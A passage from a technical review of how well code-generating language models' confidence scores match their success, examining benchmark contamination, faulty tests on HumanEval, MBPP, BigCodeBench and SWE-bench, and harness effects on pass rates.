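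Dong and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning two open models, CodeLlama and CodeGen, on HumanEval problems mixed with other code. It correctly classified 71.5% of cases as leaked or not, while the best other method reached 56.3%. It needs only the generated text, so it also works on commercial models. When they applied it to ChatGPT, the results suggested that ChatGPT had probably seen HumanEval, though a method with this error rate can't prove it.

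One way to estimate a model's pass rate without memorization is to discard exact duplicates and samples that are nearly identical to the model's main answer. Agreement methods instead count those samples as votes for the answer. One way to reconcile the two might be to count how many differently written programs agree, so that 50 copies of the same text count once.

In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) found that the method can miss contamination altogether. The experiments used much smaller models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, and compared uniformity with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The table shows how often each method correctly classified HumanEval problems for the largest model after full fine-tuning. Guessing would score 50%.

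| Copies of each problem in training | Uniform outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 64% |
| 5 | 58% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |

A model can learn from leaked problems without repeating them word for word, so varied outputs don't prove that it hasn't seen a benchmark, especially if each problem appeared only once in the training data. The models tested are tiny by current standards. Larger models memorize more easily, so checking how varied the outputs are may work better on them.

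Contamination probably doesn't explain all the good results for agreement. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, agreement had an AUROC of 0.855 for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, and more than half of those problems are later than the November 2023 cutoff that Jain and colleagues give for the model. Unless the two studies used versions with very different cutoffs, agreement must have worked reasonably well on many unseen problems. Results on HumanEval and MBPP don't provide this kind of evidence.

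### Does confidence change on new problems?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of a model's confidence in the code it generates for problems released before and after its training cutoff. Some indirect evidence exists, but it is mixed.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether StarCoder models found leaked benchmark samples more predictable than unleaked ones. They ranked 1,300 samples, half of them leaked, by perplexity. If exposure had made the models more confident, leaked samples would have made up most of the low-perplexity end of the ranking, but they usually made up only 40% to 50% of it. Exposure therefore had no visible effect on confidence, as assumed in the first worked example. However, the samples came from many tasks and three programming languages, and those differences could have hidden a small effect.

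Sela's results show that a small model can predict text much better after training on several copies of it. A single copy among millions of files may have a much smaller effect. Both studies measured confidence in existing text, and exposure could have a different effect on a model's confidence in the programs it writes.

The closest direct test comes from forecasting, where *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared questions about events before and after each model's cutoff. Models were more accurate on the earlier questions, by up to 0.26. Google's Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities on those questions, so their confidence changed with exposure. Anthropic's models had a similar advantage in accuracy but did not give more extreme probabilities, which the paper suggests may result from calibration training.

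If the same difference exists for code, contamination would affect the two families differently. Models whose confidence stays the same on familiar problems would seem less overconfident in tests on old problems than they are on new ones. For models whose confidence rises on familiar problems, the calibration error might change less, but mixing old and new problems would inflate AUROC.

Overconfidence can also occur without any sign of contamination. Michael and colleagues checked their life expectancy test for signs that models were recalling the official tables. In the 4,188 answers with no such signs, about half the total, the models were still overconfident, and more so on harder questions.

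A first test for code could use existing data. Campos and colleagues have released the token probabilities and test results for their models' answers, and each LiveCodeBench problem has a date and a difficulty label. With reliable cutoff dates, a researcher could compare confidence and pass rates on older and newer problems of the same difficulty. Including a model with a cutoff before May 2023 would help show whether the newer problems were simply harder.

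## Whether passing the tests means the code is right

Calibration studies compare confidence with test results, so errors in the tests can look like miscalibration. Tests can reject correct code (a false fail), which lowers the pass rate, or accept incorrect code (a false pass), which raises it. Audits since 2023 have found many errors of both kinds.

### What faulty tests do to the numbers

Let p be the true chance that a program is correct, a the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and b the share of incorrect programs that they accept. The observed pass rate is

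pass rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of its programs are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the tests reject 10% of correct programs and accept 5% of incorrect ones, the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and the model looks overconfident by 0.07. Suppose instead that it states a confidence of 0.5 and half of its programs are correct. If the tests accept all of those and 20% of the incorrect ones, the pass rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the model looks underconfident by 0.10.

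The table applies both sets of error rates to a perfectly calibrated model at five levels of confidence.

| Confidence and true chance | Pass rate, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 | Pass rate, a = 0 and b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

False fails distort measured calibration most at high confidence, where most programs are correct, and false passes distort it most at low confidence. When tests make both errors, the errors cancel at p = b / (a + b), which is one third in the middle column. The model looks overconfident above that point and slightly underconfident below it.

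Platt scaling can't fix this, because it fits confidence to the test results. It would lower the 0.8 in the first example to 0.73, although 80% of the programs are correct. Someone who knew both error rates could calculate the true share of correct programs as (pass rate − b) / (1 − a − b), but benchmarks rarely report those rates.

Faulty tests also weaken AUROC. If the errors have nothing to do with confidence, then

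observed AUROC − 0.5 = (c₁ − c₀) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where c₁ is the share of passing programs that are correct and c₀ the share of failing programs that are correct. In the first example, 99% of the passing programs are correct, but so are 30% of the failing ones, and a true AUROC of 0.80 shrinks to 0.71.

The loss is much greater for a strong model. If 95% of its programs are correct and the tests make errors at the same rates, two thirds of the programs that fail the tests are correct, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.60. This may partly explain why an agreement score was no better than guessing at predicting Claude Opus 4.5's few failures on easy LiveCodeBench problems.

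The formulas treat test errors as random, but a broken test usually rejects nearly every program written for its problem. This causes the most trouble for methods based on agreement between samples. If 100 correct programs agree and the test is wrong, the model appears to have made the same mistake 100 times.

### Incorrect code that passes

The EvalPlus project brought false passes to wide attention in 2023, when it released HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. GPT-4o passed 90% of HumanEval in the study by Matton and colleagues and 85% of HumanEval+ in the one by Gros and Devanbu. The set-ups differ, so the five-point gap gives only a rough idea of the extra tests' effect. If the whole gap came from false passes, a third of GPT-4o's incorrect programs would have passed the original tests.

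Adding tests doesn't change a model's confidence, so each percentage point the pass rate falls adds a point to the model's overconfidence. The early results on HumanEval and MBPP, which already showed that average token probability was too high, therefore probably understated the overconfidence.

Contest problems have more thorough tests, but most contest sites keep them secret, so benchmark builders generate replacements. *CodeElo* (2025) argues that these are often weaker than the originals, which experienced competitors design to break plausible wrong solutions, and that they let many wrong solutions pass. It lists LiveCodeBench among the affected benchmarks. LiveCodeBench's weak tests are probably mostly those for its LeetCode problems, since its AtCoder problems come with the site's own tests.

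*OJBench* (2025) graded models on the same contest problems with more and more tests, and every model's score fell, including those of strong reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) relies on established contest judges such as Codeforces instead of writing its own tests, because good tests are "notoriously hard" to create.

Official tests can miss errors too. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a system called Arbiter that searches for inputs on which a program fails. Arbiter found such inputs for two submissions that had received full marks on the official tests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One submission contained a loop whose number of repetitions grew with the square of the size of the largest group of cows playing the same strategy. Arbiter put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop needed 40 billion repetitions and the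 program exceeded the time limit. The other submission gave a wrong answer. These two cases show that such errors exist, but not how common they are.

In large projects, tests can also miss damage elsewhere in the code. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that these files may not cover everything a model's patch affects. The tests may not even check the intended behaviour. One issue in Django, a Python web framework, requires the code to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test tries only passwords that are already text, and *SWE-ABS* (2026) found 25 incorrect patches that skip the conversion but still pass.

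According to *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), the 2025 project UTBoost generated extra tests for two versions of SWE-bench and found 345 patches wrongly marked as passing. Correcting these errors changed 18 rankings on one leaderboard and 11 on the other.

### Correct code that fails

The simplest check for false fails is to run a benchmark's own solutions against its tests. Spiess and colleagues dropped the roughly 75 MBPP problems whose solutions failed. They attribute the failures to faulty reference code or tests, or possibly to a lack of the necessary software environment, network access or computing time.

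Excluding the 75 problems affects the calibration results. GPT-3.5 passed 72% of the remaining problems. If it had failed all 75, its pass rate would have been about 66%, and its average token probability would have looked overconfident by roughly 0.20 instead of 0.14. The check can also miss faulty tests, because a test can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones.

Some tests are flaky, meaning the same code can pass on one run and fail on the next. Spiess and colleagues found that 6.89% of the completions identical to the original line in their line-completion data failed at least one test. After a closer look, they blamed network conditions, test order, and other features of the environment.

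Their own totals suggest the problem was considerably worse. GPT-3.5 matched the original line in 24.0% of cases and passed the tests in 33.2%, and about half of the passing completions were not exact matches. These figures are consistent only if the 6.89% is a share of all completions, as in this table.

| Share of all completions | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original line | 17.1% | 6.9% | 24.0% |
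| Different from the original line | 16.1% | 59.9% | 76.0% |

On this reading, the tests rejected about 29% of the completions that restored the original code. This affects how to interpret the study's most quoted result, that only 52% of completions with an average token probability above 0.9 passed. If the tests rejected 29% of all correct completions and accepted no incorrect ones, about 73% of those high-confidence completions were correct. If they rejected only 7%, the overall failure rate the dataset's author observed, the figure is 56%. The model is overconfident in both cases, but much less so in the first.

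*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) audited all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, mostly using language models. Two models argued over solutions to each task. Another model then read the debate, the task description, the tests and the reference solution, and listed any faults. It flagged 646 tasks (57%). A task could have several faults, and the table shows which way each kind is likely to bias the verdict.

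| Fault | Number found | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Description has more than one reasonable reading | 552 | Correct code fails |
| Test crashes or demands something impossible | 358 | Correct code fails |
| Test accepts trivial solutions | 243 | Incorrect code passes |
| Description is wrong or contradicts itself | 72 | Correct code fails |
| Description gives away the implementation | 6 | Task becomes easier |

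One task is to produce a series with as many dates as there are days in a range, counting both endpoints. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test requires nine. Another task is to clean up the names of three files, all of which become "txt". The test requires three files called "txt" in the same folder, which no file system allows.

The 57% is probably higher than the share of tasks that give wrong verdicts. About a quarter of the faults were minor and might confuse a reader without changing the result. An ambiguous description also does no harm when a model's code happens to match the reading that the tests check for. The main check on the auditing model's judgments of fairness was a comparison with a stronger model on five tasks, and the two agreed on all five. The audit did independently find nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly, which means many of the problems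 are real.

A broader model-run audit gives a lower figure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 14.1% of the coding tasks. The two audits covered different tasks and used different definitions, so either rate is hard to use in the formula for the pass rate.

### Requirements that appear only in the tests

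Benchmarks have to hide their test cases, but the requirements those cases check should be public. *Relic* (2026) gives an example. If the task is to write a program that reads any valid JSON file, a JSON file the model hasn't seen is a fair test. If the task specifies JSON and CSV but the tests also require YAML, a program can meet every stated requirement and still fail.

OpenAI found many such cases when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, in the same study that reported contamination. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Tests in 35.5% enforced a particular implementation, and tests in another 18.8% checked for features that the description didn't mention.

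In one of these problems, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the description. A working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three separate issues, and its tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set of 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. The faults are also concentrated among failures, which a confidence score is supposed to predict.

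OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The faults include overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

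Models can pass broken tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, possibly through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code. The audit therefore can't show whether the true success rate is above or below 80%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which introduced a cleaned-up version in October, describes two more audits by language models. One compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and the other examined failed attempts to decide whether the model or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 tasks. OpenAI's agents also flagged 200, though not necessarily the same ones.

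*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), from the same month, tested what happens when models do get the missing names. It covers 68 SWE-bench Pro tasks in which the tests and the reference solution share a newly introduced name. Each model attempted every task once with the ordinary description and once with a short list of the shared names, their locations and how to call them. The list came from the reference solution but didn't describe how anything should work.

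| Share of 68 tasks solved | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 29.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 14.7% |

If a model's confidence matched its success rate with the list, it would look overconfident by 12 to 19 points when tested without it. As a share of what each model could solve with the list, the apparent false-fail rate ranges from 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 80% for MiniMax. Stronger models may be better at guessing what the tests check. If so, no single false-fail rate for a benchmark would apply to every model.

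These estimates are rough because a list of names and locations can also help a model plan its solution. Names alone made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 37 tasks with them and 38 without. With only one attempt at each of 68 tasks, results can easily vary by several points.

A stricter comparison keeps the programs fixed and changes only the tests. In *Longtail-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches for a task that required the software to accept a description in a certain text format. The original tests also required the software to convert descriptions from another format, which the task never mentioned. All three patches failed the original tests and passed the repaired ones. A high confidence score for those patches would have been badly wrong under the original tests and right under the repaired ones.

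Hidden names are a problem in more specialized languages too. *ALIAS* (2026) studied 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave, and found that 78 task descriptions leave out a name the grader needs. In one task, all five of a model's answers failed a grader that checked for the hidden names but passed one that checked behaviour.

### When extra tests add errors

Adding tests reduces false passes, but a new test can also reject code that follows the prompt, by enforcing a requirement the prompt doesn't state. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for finding gaps in a benchmark's tests, warns of this risk. Its method checks whether the prompt states each tested behaviour and, if not, whether other models' attempts suggest that a programmer could have inferred it.

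It can be hard to tell a fair test from one that is too strict. A Django task asks for an old feature to be marked as outdated, which means showing a warning when someone uses it. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) notes that the tests check the warning's exact wording. Checking that a warning appears is fair, but checking its wording rejects correct solutions that phrase it differently.

The audit in *CodeAssay* (2026) fixed task descriptions and reference solutions and removed tests that correct code couldn't pass, yet the number of individual checks on 135 tasks still rose from 814 to 1,242. Regrading 1,890 existing programs after these repairs changed 170 verdicts (9.0%), with 83 programs going from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

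The overall pass rate therefore rose by only four programs, or 0.2 percentage points. A model that gave every program the same confidence would have had nearly the same calibration error before and after the audit. Wrong verdicts affect measures of ranking more. If about half the programs are correct, error rates of this size would make a true AUROC of 0.80 look like 0.75. A stable pass rate is thus weak evidence that individual verdicts are right.

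*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that no number of tests can guarantee that a program is correct, since tests only sample its behaviour. It proposes requiring a computer-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. This would prevent programs that violate the specification from passing. But someone still has to write the specification, and if it leaves out a requirement or adds one that the user never stated, a correct proof can support the wrong verdict.

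### Other definitions of "correct"

Even with perfect tests, passing them is only one definition of correct code, and a different definition can reverse a finding about calibration. On line completion, Spiess and colleagues found that raw confidence was well calibrated when "correct" meant matching the original line exactly, but not when it meant passing the tests.

Total probability is the model's probability of writing one particular text, so it is naturally related to exact matching. Exact matching counts a line as wrong if it does the same job as the reference in different words, even though it would pass the tests. For GPT-3.5, total probability was about 15 percentage points below the 33% of completions that passed. Comparing it with the exact-match rate of 24% instead removes more than half of that gap.

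The same change makes average token probability look worse. It was about 0.46 too high for GPT-3.5 when "correct" meant passing the tests, so it would be about 0.55 too high for exact matches. Whether the switch improves calibration depends on whether a confidence measure starts above or below the pass rate.

Exact matching avoids flaky tests but is far too strict for most uses, since about half of the completions that passed the tests differed from the original code. The results for program repair in SStubs and for code revision use exact matching, so they can't be compared directly with skill scores for whole functions, which were judged by tests.

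Siddiq and colleagues found in a June 2026 study that models were better calibrated about security than about whether their code works. They asked each model how likely the code was to be secure "assuming the code passes functional tests", but they counted a program as secure only if it passed every functional test and resisted a known attack. A program that failed a functional test therefore counted as not secure, even though the model had been asked to assume it would pass.

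Suppose 60% of a model's programs work and 80% of the working ones are secure. The right answer to the question is 0.8, but only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the programs are labeled "secure". A model that answers correctly would look overconfident by 0.32.

This mismatch can't explain why calibration was better for security, because it makes security confidence look too high. It may partly explain why Siddiq and colleagues report better calibration on their self-contained tasks when they filtered out broken code before the security check. Filtering makes the label fit the question, so calibration would improve somewhat even if the models' judgment stayed the same.

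The "secure" label also has false passes, because each task tests for a specific type of vulnerability. Code that resists the known attack may still have another weakness.

For a working developer, "correct" may mean code that a project would accept. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation research organization METR, compared SWE-bench Verified's automated grader with the judgment of people who maintain software projects. METR found that many passing patches did not meet the maintainers' standard. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, the maintainers would reject about half of them.

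At that rate, a model with a confidence of 0.6 that passes 60% of the tests is perfectly calibrated for test results but overconfident by about 0.30 for accepted code. METR cautions that agents might do better with human feedback, which developers normally get during review but the models in this comparison did not. A team that wants to predict acceptance would need to fit the model's confidence scores to reviewers' decisions, because even a flawless test suite doesn't measure whether reviewers would accept the code.

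## How the test harness changes the pass rate

Correct code can fail even when the task description and tests are sound, because the harness may never run it or may run it without something it needs. These failures, like faulty tests, make the model look more overconfident than it is.

### From a reply to a verdict

In BigCodeBench's task about random employee ages, a model that can write the function may still fail at several points.

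The harness first turns the task into a prompt. Prompts for instruction-tuned models normally use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply. According to the official BigCodeBench leaderboard, some of these models have no template in their configuration. Without the right format, a model may continue the task description instead of answering it. The leaderboard also marks models tested without "response prefilling", in which the harness supplies the start of the reply. Without prefilling, a model may write out its reasoning before the code.

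On MBPP, the prompt also needs to give the function's name, because the tests call the function by that name. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) includes a separate run that adds the expected name to every MBPP prompt.

The model then writes until it finishes or reaches the output limit. If the limit cuts a program off in the middle of a line, the program usually can't run. A model can also reach the limit before it starts the code, as Nemotron often did in Klassert's study. *TAROT* (2026), a study of how to train code models, compares performance at limits of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

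Next, the harness must find the code in the reply, which may also contain explanations, examples or several drafts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes an extraction problem on HumanEval+ when models put their code inside JSON, a structured text format. JSON represents a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n. Some replies escape line breaks twice, so the extracted program contains those two characters instead of line breaks. Pass rates are close to zero unless the harness corrects this.

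Campos and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of their LiveCodeBench results because its inconsistent formatting caused extraction problems. Counting its unreadable replies as failures would have mixed extraction errors with the model's own mistakes.

The extracted program then needs the right versions of the right libraries. EvalScope runs BigCodeBench in a sandbox with more than 70 Python libraries installed. If one is missing, any program that imports it crashes. *OpenCoder* (2024), the technical report for the OpenCoder models, explains that models often learn outdated library functions from old training data. Code that uses these functions may work with an older version of a library but crash with a newer one.

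Network access can also affect whether a program passes. BigCodeBench's launch post, *The Next Generation of HumanEval* (2024), shows a task in which a program connects to a website. The test replaces Python's built-in connection tool with a stand-in that returns fixed text, so it needs no real connection. But the benchmark lets models choose their own functions, and a program that connects through another library could bypass the stand-in and fail in a sandbox with no internet access.

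Time and memory limits can also turn a pass into a failure. *PromptResponse* (2026) timed generated HumanEval programs and found that nearly all finished in under 0.2 seconds, but on one problem 24 of 40 runs took 1.8 to 17.4 seconds. *TAROT* stops each test after 10 seconds, which would reject at least the slowest of these runs, while EvalScope allows 240 seconds per BigCodeBench problem. A harness needs some limit, because one program in *PromptResponse* ran for 31 minutes before it ran out of memory.

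Finally, the harness has to record the result correctly. The scorer in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* counts a pass only if a success signal appears after the tests finish. Without this requirement, a program that exits normally before the tests finish could count as a pass.

### What "calibrated Pass@1" repairs

BigCodeBench's Complete prompts begin with import statements and constants that the function needs. BigCodeBench reports that instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, sometimes omit these lines from their answers, and calls this "model laziness". Omitting them is also a reasonable way to answer, because the prompt already contains them.

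In the age task, the prompt imports Python's "random" and "statistics" modules and sets a constant, AGE_RANGE, to 22 and 60. If the model returns only the function, Python stops with an error when the function uses "random", because the name is undefined, and the answer fails. Calibrated Pass@1 restores the missing setup before the tests run, so the same function can pass.

The repair can't complete a program that the output limit cut off, install a missing library or find code that the extractor missed. BigCodeBench's clean-up tool can save answers with or without the repair, so two teams can report different pass rates for the same answers. Inspect Evals handles the problem in the prompt, telling the model to include the import statements and use the same variable names as the header.

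The launch post gives GPT-4o a calibrated score of 61.1% on Complete and 51.1% on Instruct, but no uncalibrated scores, so it doesn't show how much the repair adds to either score.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much undefined names, which can result from missing imports, lower the pass rate. Without any intervention, 7.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's BigCodeBench answers stopped because they used an undefined name, so fixing these errors could have raised the pass rate by at most 7.3 percentage points. A method that steers the model away from undefined names cut the share to 3.3%, but the pass rate rose only from 20.2% to 20.8%, evidently because most of the affected programs had other faults. With the same method, a 15-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 30.6% to 31.6%.

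The repair may help chat models more than these gains suggest. Steering a model away from undefined names differs from restoring imports, and a chat model that routinely returns only the function would benefit much more.

### Measured effects on the same model

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* graded the same HumanEval and MBPP answers with two scorers. Pass@k was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points higher with the newer one. The older scorer couldn't process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and gave every answer to them a zero, which capped its HumanEval scores at 93.3%.

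Differences between research teams can be larger. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) and *OpenCoder* both give scores for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct:

| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder report | OpenCoder report |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 33.5% | 39.6% |
| MBPP | 54.0% | 39.9% |
| MBPP+ | 44.4% | 33.6% |

The gap on MBPP+ is about 41 of the 378 problems. The OpenCoder report has the higher score on HumanEval+ but the lower scores on MBPP and MBPP+, so neither set-up is consistently stricter. Differences in prompting or extraction are the most likely cause, though neither report identifies one. With the average confidence of 0.922 from Rathnasuriya and Yang's MBPP+ results, the model would look overconfident by 48 percentage points using one report's pass rate and by 59 using the other's.

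The machine that runs the tests can also affect the results. In *Collaborating on BigCodeBench Evaluator*, terryyz, a member of the group behind BigCodeBench, reports that users got different results on different machines even with the benchmark's ready-made Docker image, which contains the software needed to run it. terryyz attributes this mainly to differences in setup and configuration.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measures the effect of hardware limits using Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model works as an agent, running commands and installing software over many steps. Anthropic varied the computing resources across six settings and kept the model, tasks and agent software the same.

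The strictest setting gave each task exactly its recommended resources and killed its container, the isolated environment it runs in, as soon as the task exceeded them, so a brief spike in memory was enough to end an attempt. Infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of tasks at this setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

Tripling the resources allowed under the strictest setting removed most of the infrastructure errors, but the success rate stayed within the range expected from chance because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely then raised the success rate by almost four points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model use methods that the tighter limits ruled out. On a task about fitting a statistical network, for example, some models began by installing several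 large libraries and ran out of memory under tight limits. A model that wrote the mathematics itself could avoid the problem.

The pass rate was six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

The runtime environment can also affect results on static benchmarks that score code by running it, as BigCodeBench's users have found, although Anthropic says it doesn't. The effect should usually be smaller than in these agent tests, because the model has finished writing before the program runs, so extra memory can't change its approach.

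In research on agents, "harness" often means the software that manages the agent's conversation and tools. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of this software on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with tight limits on context and time. The same model solved 43 tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second, which shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. This kind of harness changes the code the model writes, whereas a faulty test harness changes the verdict on finished code.

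Some variation comes from chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that the pass rate from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The pass rate varied even with the model's temperature set to zero. According to a copy of BigCodeBench's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, batch size and software version can also change a model's answers when randomness is off. A gap of two or three points between studies could therefore be due to these effects alone, but a much larger gap needs another explanation.

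### When failures look more confident than passes

In Rathnasuriya and Yang's BigCodeBench results, the two models with higher average confidence in their failures than in their passes, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also had the lowest pass rates. CodeLlama's average confidence was 0.956 for failures and 0.943 for passes, and Qwen2.5-Coder's was 0.920 for failures and 0.897 for passes. Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that these models are most confident when they are wrong.

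Published scores for the same models are several times higher. The table uses the Instruct form of the full benchmark. The scores come from *OpenCoder*, and the Qwen report has identical figures for the three models it covers. The two reports may share a source, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

| | Rathnasuriya and Yang | Published score | Published ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
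| CodeLlama-7B | 6.5% | 21.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.2% | 41.0% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 20.6% | 35.5% (6.7B version) | 1.7 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 23.8% | 40.3% | 1.7 |

Rathnasuriya and Yang don't state which prompt form they used. Instruct is the harder form, so a comparison with Complete scores would probably show a larger gap. The task set can't explain the difference either, because their counts add up to all 1,140 tasks.

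The low scores are also implausible compared with other published results. CodeLlama's 6.5% is below the lowest scores in the Hugging Face leaderboard data, which are 7.9% on Complete and 7.0% on Instruct. That data includes models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. According to the Qwen report, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scores 11.1% on Instruct, higher than the 8.2% that Rathnasuriya and Yang found for a version 14 times its size.

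On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, their pass rates for DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder are within about two percentage points of the published ones, and their CodeLlama pass rates are equally close to those in the Qwen report. This suggests the problem is in the BigCodeBench set-up rather than the models they ran. The exception is Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 71.3% on HumanEval+ against a published 84.1%, and 65.9% on MBPP+ against 71.7%. The prompts or code extraction used for it may have lowered its scores on those benchmarks too.

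A harness that rejected correct programs at random would lower the pass rate but couldn't produce the reversal. If correct programs have an average confidence of 0.943 and incorrect ones 0.930, random rejections would add some correct programs to the recorded failures, whose average confidence would then lie between those two values. For that average to reach 0.956, the failures must include a group with unusually high confidence.

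The published statistics suggest that such a group exists. For the least confident tenth of the tokens in each answer, CodeLlama's average confidence is 0.602 for passes and 0.730 for failures, and it varies more than twice as much among failures. The table compares the reported figures for CodeLlama's failures with a hypothetical mixture, in which 68% of the failures have the same distribution as the passes and the model is almost certain of every token in the other 32%. The 32% is chosen to match the first row, and the median assumes a bell curve.

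| CodeLlama's failures on BigCodeBench | Mixture | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident tenth, mean | 0.73 | 0.730 |
| Least confident tenth, standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.204 |
| Least confident tenth, median | 0.66 | 0.668 |
| All tokens, mean | 0.96 | 0.956 |
| All tokens, standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.039 |

Under the mixture, about 340 of CodeLlama's 1,065 failures would be near-certain answers. This would also explain why no answer in its most confident quarter passed, since that quarter has only 285 answers and these failures could fill it. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a group of about 280 answers whose least certain tokens have a confidence near 0.9 fits similarly well.

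Replies that contain no usable program could easily have high token probabilities. A model stuck in a loop repeats the same text until it reaches the output limit, and each repetition makes the next more predictable. A model that copies the long prompt back, or stops almost at once, may also give nearly every token a high probability. A wrong chat template could cause any of these problems in some models but not others. The harness would record all these replies as failures, so the model would appear most confident when wrong, even though it had not attempted the task.

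DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder show no reversal, and their failures vary in confidence about as much as their passes. But each reaches only about 59% of its published score, and the similar loss suggests a second problem that affects all four models, such as missing libraries. If that problem alone had cut every score in the same proportion, CodeLlama would have had about 146 passes and Qwen2.5-Coder about 273. They had 75 and 94, which is 71 and 179 fewer, and the near-certain groups are large enough to account for these differences.

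This explanation is an inference from averages and spreads. The near-certain answers might instead be complete programs containing mistakes the model was confident about, as Rathnasuriya and Yang's interpretation implies. Their paper doesn't give the output limit, the extraction method or whether they used the calibrated setting, and it refers readers to a project website for implementation details. Reading a few dozen of the most confident failures should show which explanation is right.

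Until someone does, the reversal is weak evidence that these models are more confident in wrong code than in right code. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. If Qwen2.5-Coder's confidence stayed the same and its pass rate were 41.0%, its overconfidence would fall from 84 points to 51 and its raw skill score would rise from −9.3 to about −1.1. CodeLlama's skill score would rise from −12.9 to about −3.2. Both models would still score much worse than if they always stated their pass rate as their confidence.

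### What a calibration study should report

A single count of failures combines wrong programs with programs that never ran properly. Most harnesses could separate at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No code found in the reply | Output limit, prompt format, extraction or the model |
| Code that Python can't read | Output limit, extraction or the model |
| Missing library or undefined name | Test environment, missing setup lines or the model |
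| Time or memory limit reached | Limits set too low or inefficient code |
| Test ran and found a wrong result | Usually the model, if the test is sound |

Only the last row is fairly direct evidence of wrong code. A study could report its calibration measures twice, once for all replies and once for programs that ran to a result. If the findings change a lot, the confidence score may mostly be detecting missing or broken replies, as it may have done for gpt-oss-20B on LiveCodeBench. The results should still include programs that crash, because some crash from wrong code, such as an import of a library the model invented.

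*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* logs which method extracted the code from each reply, so that researchers can distinguish formatting failures from reasoning failures.

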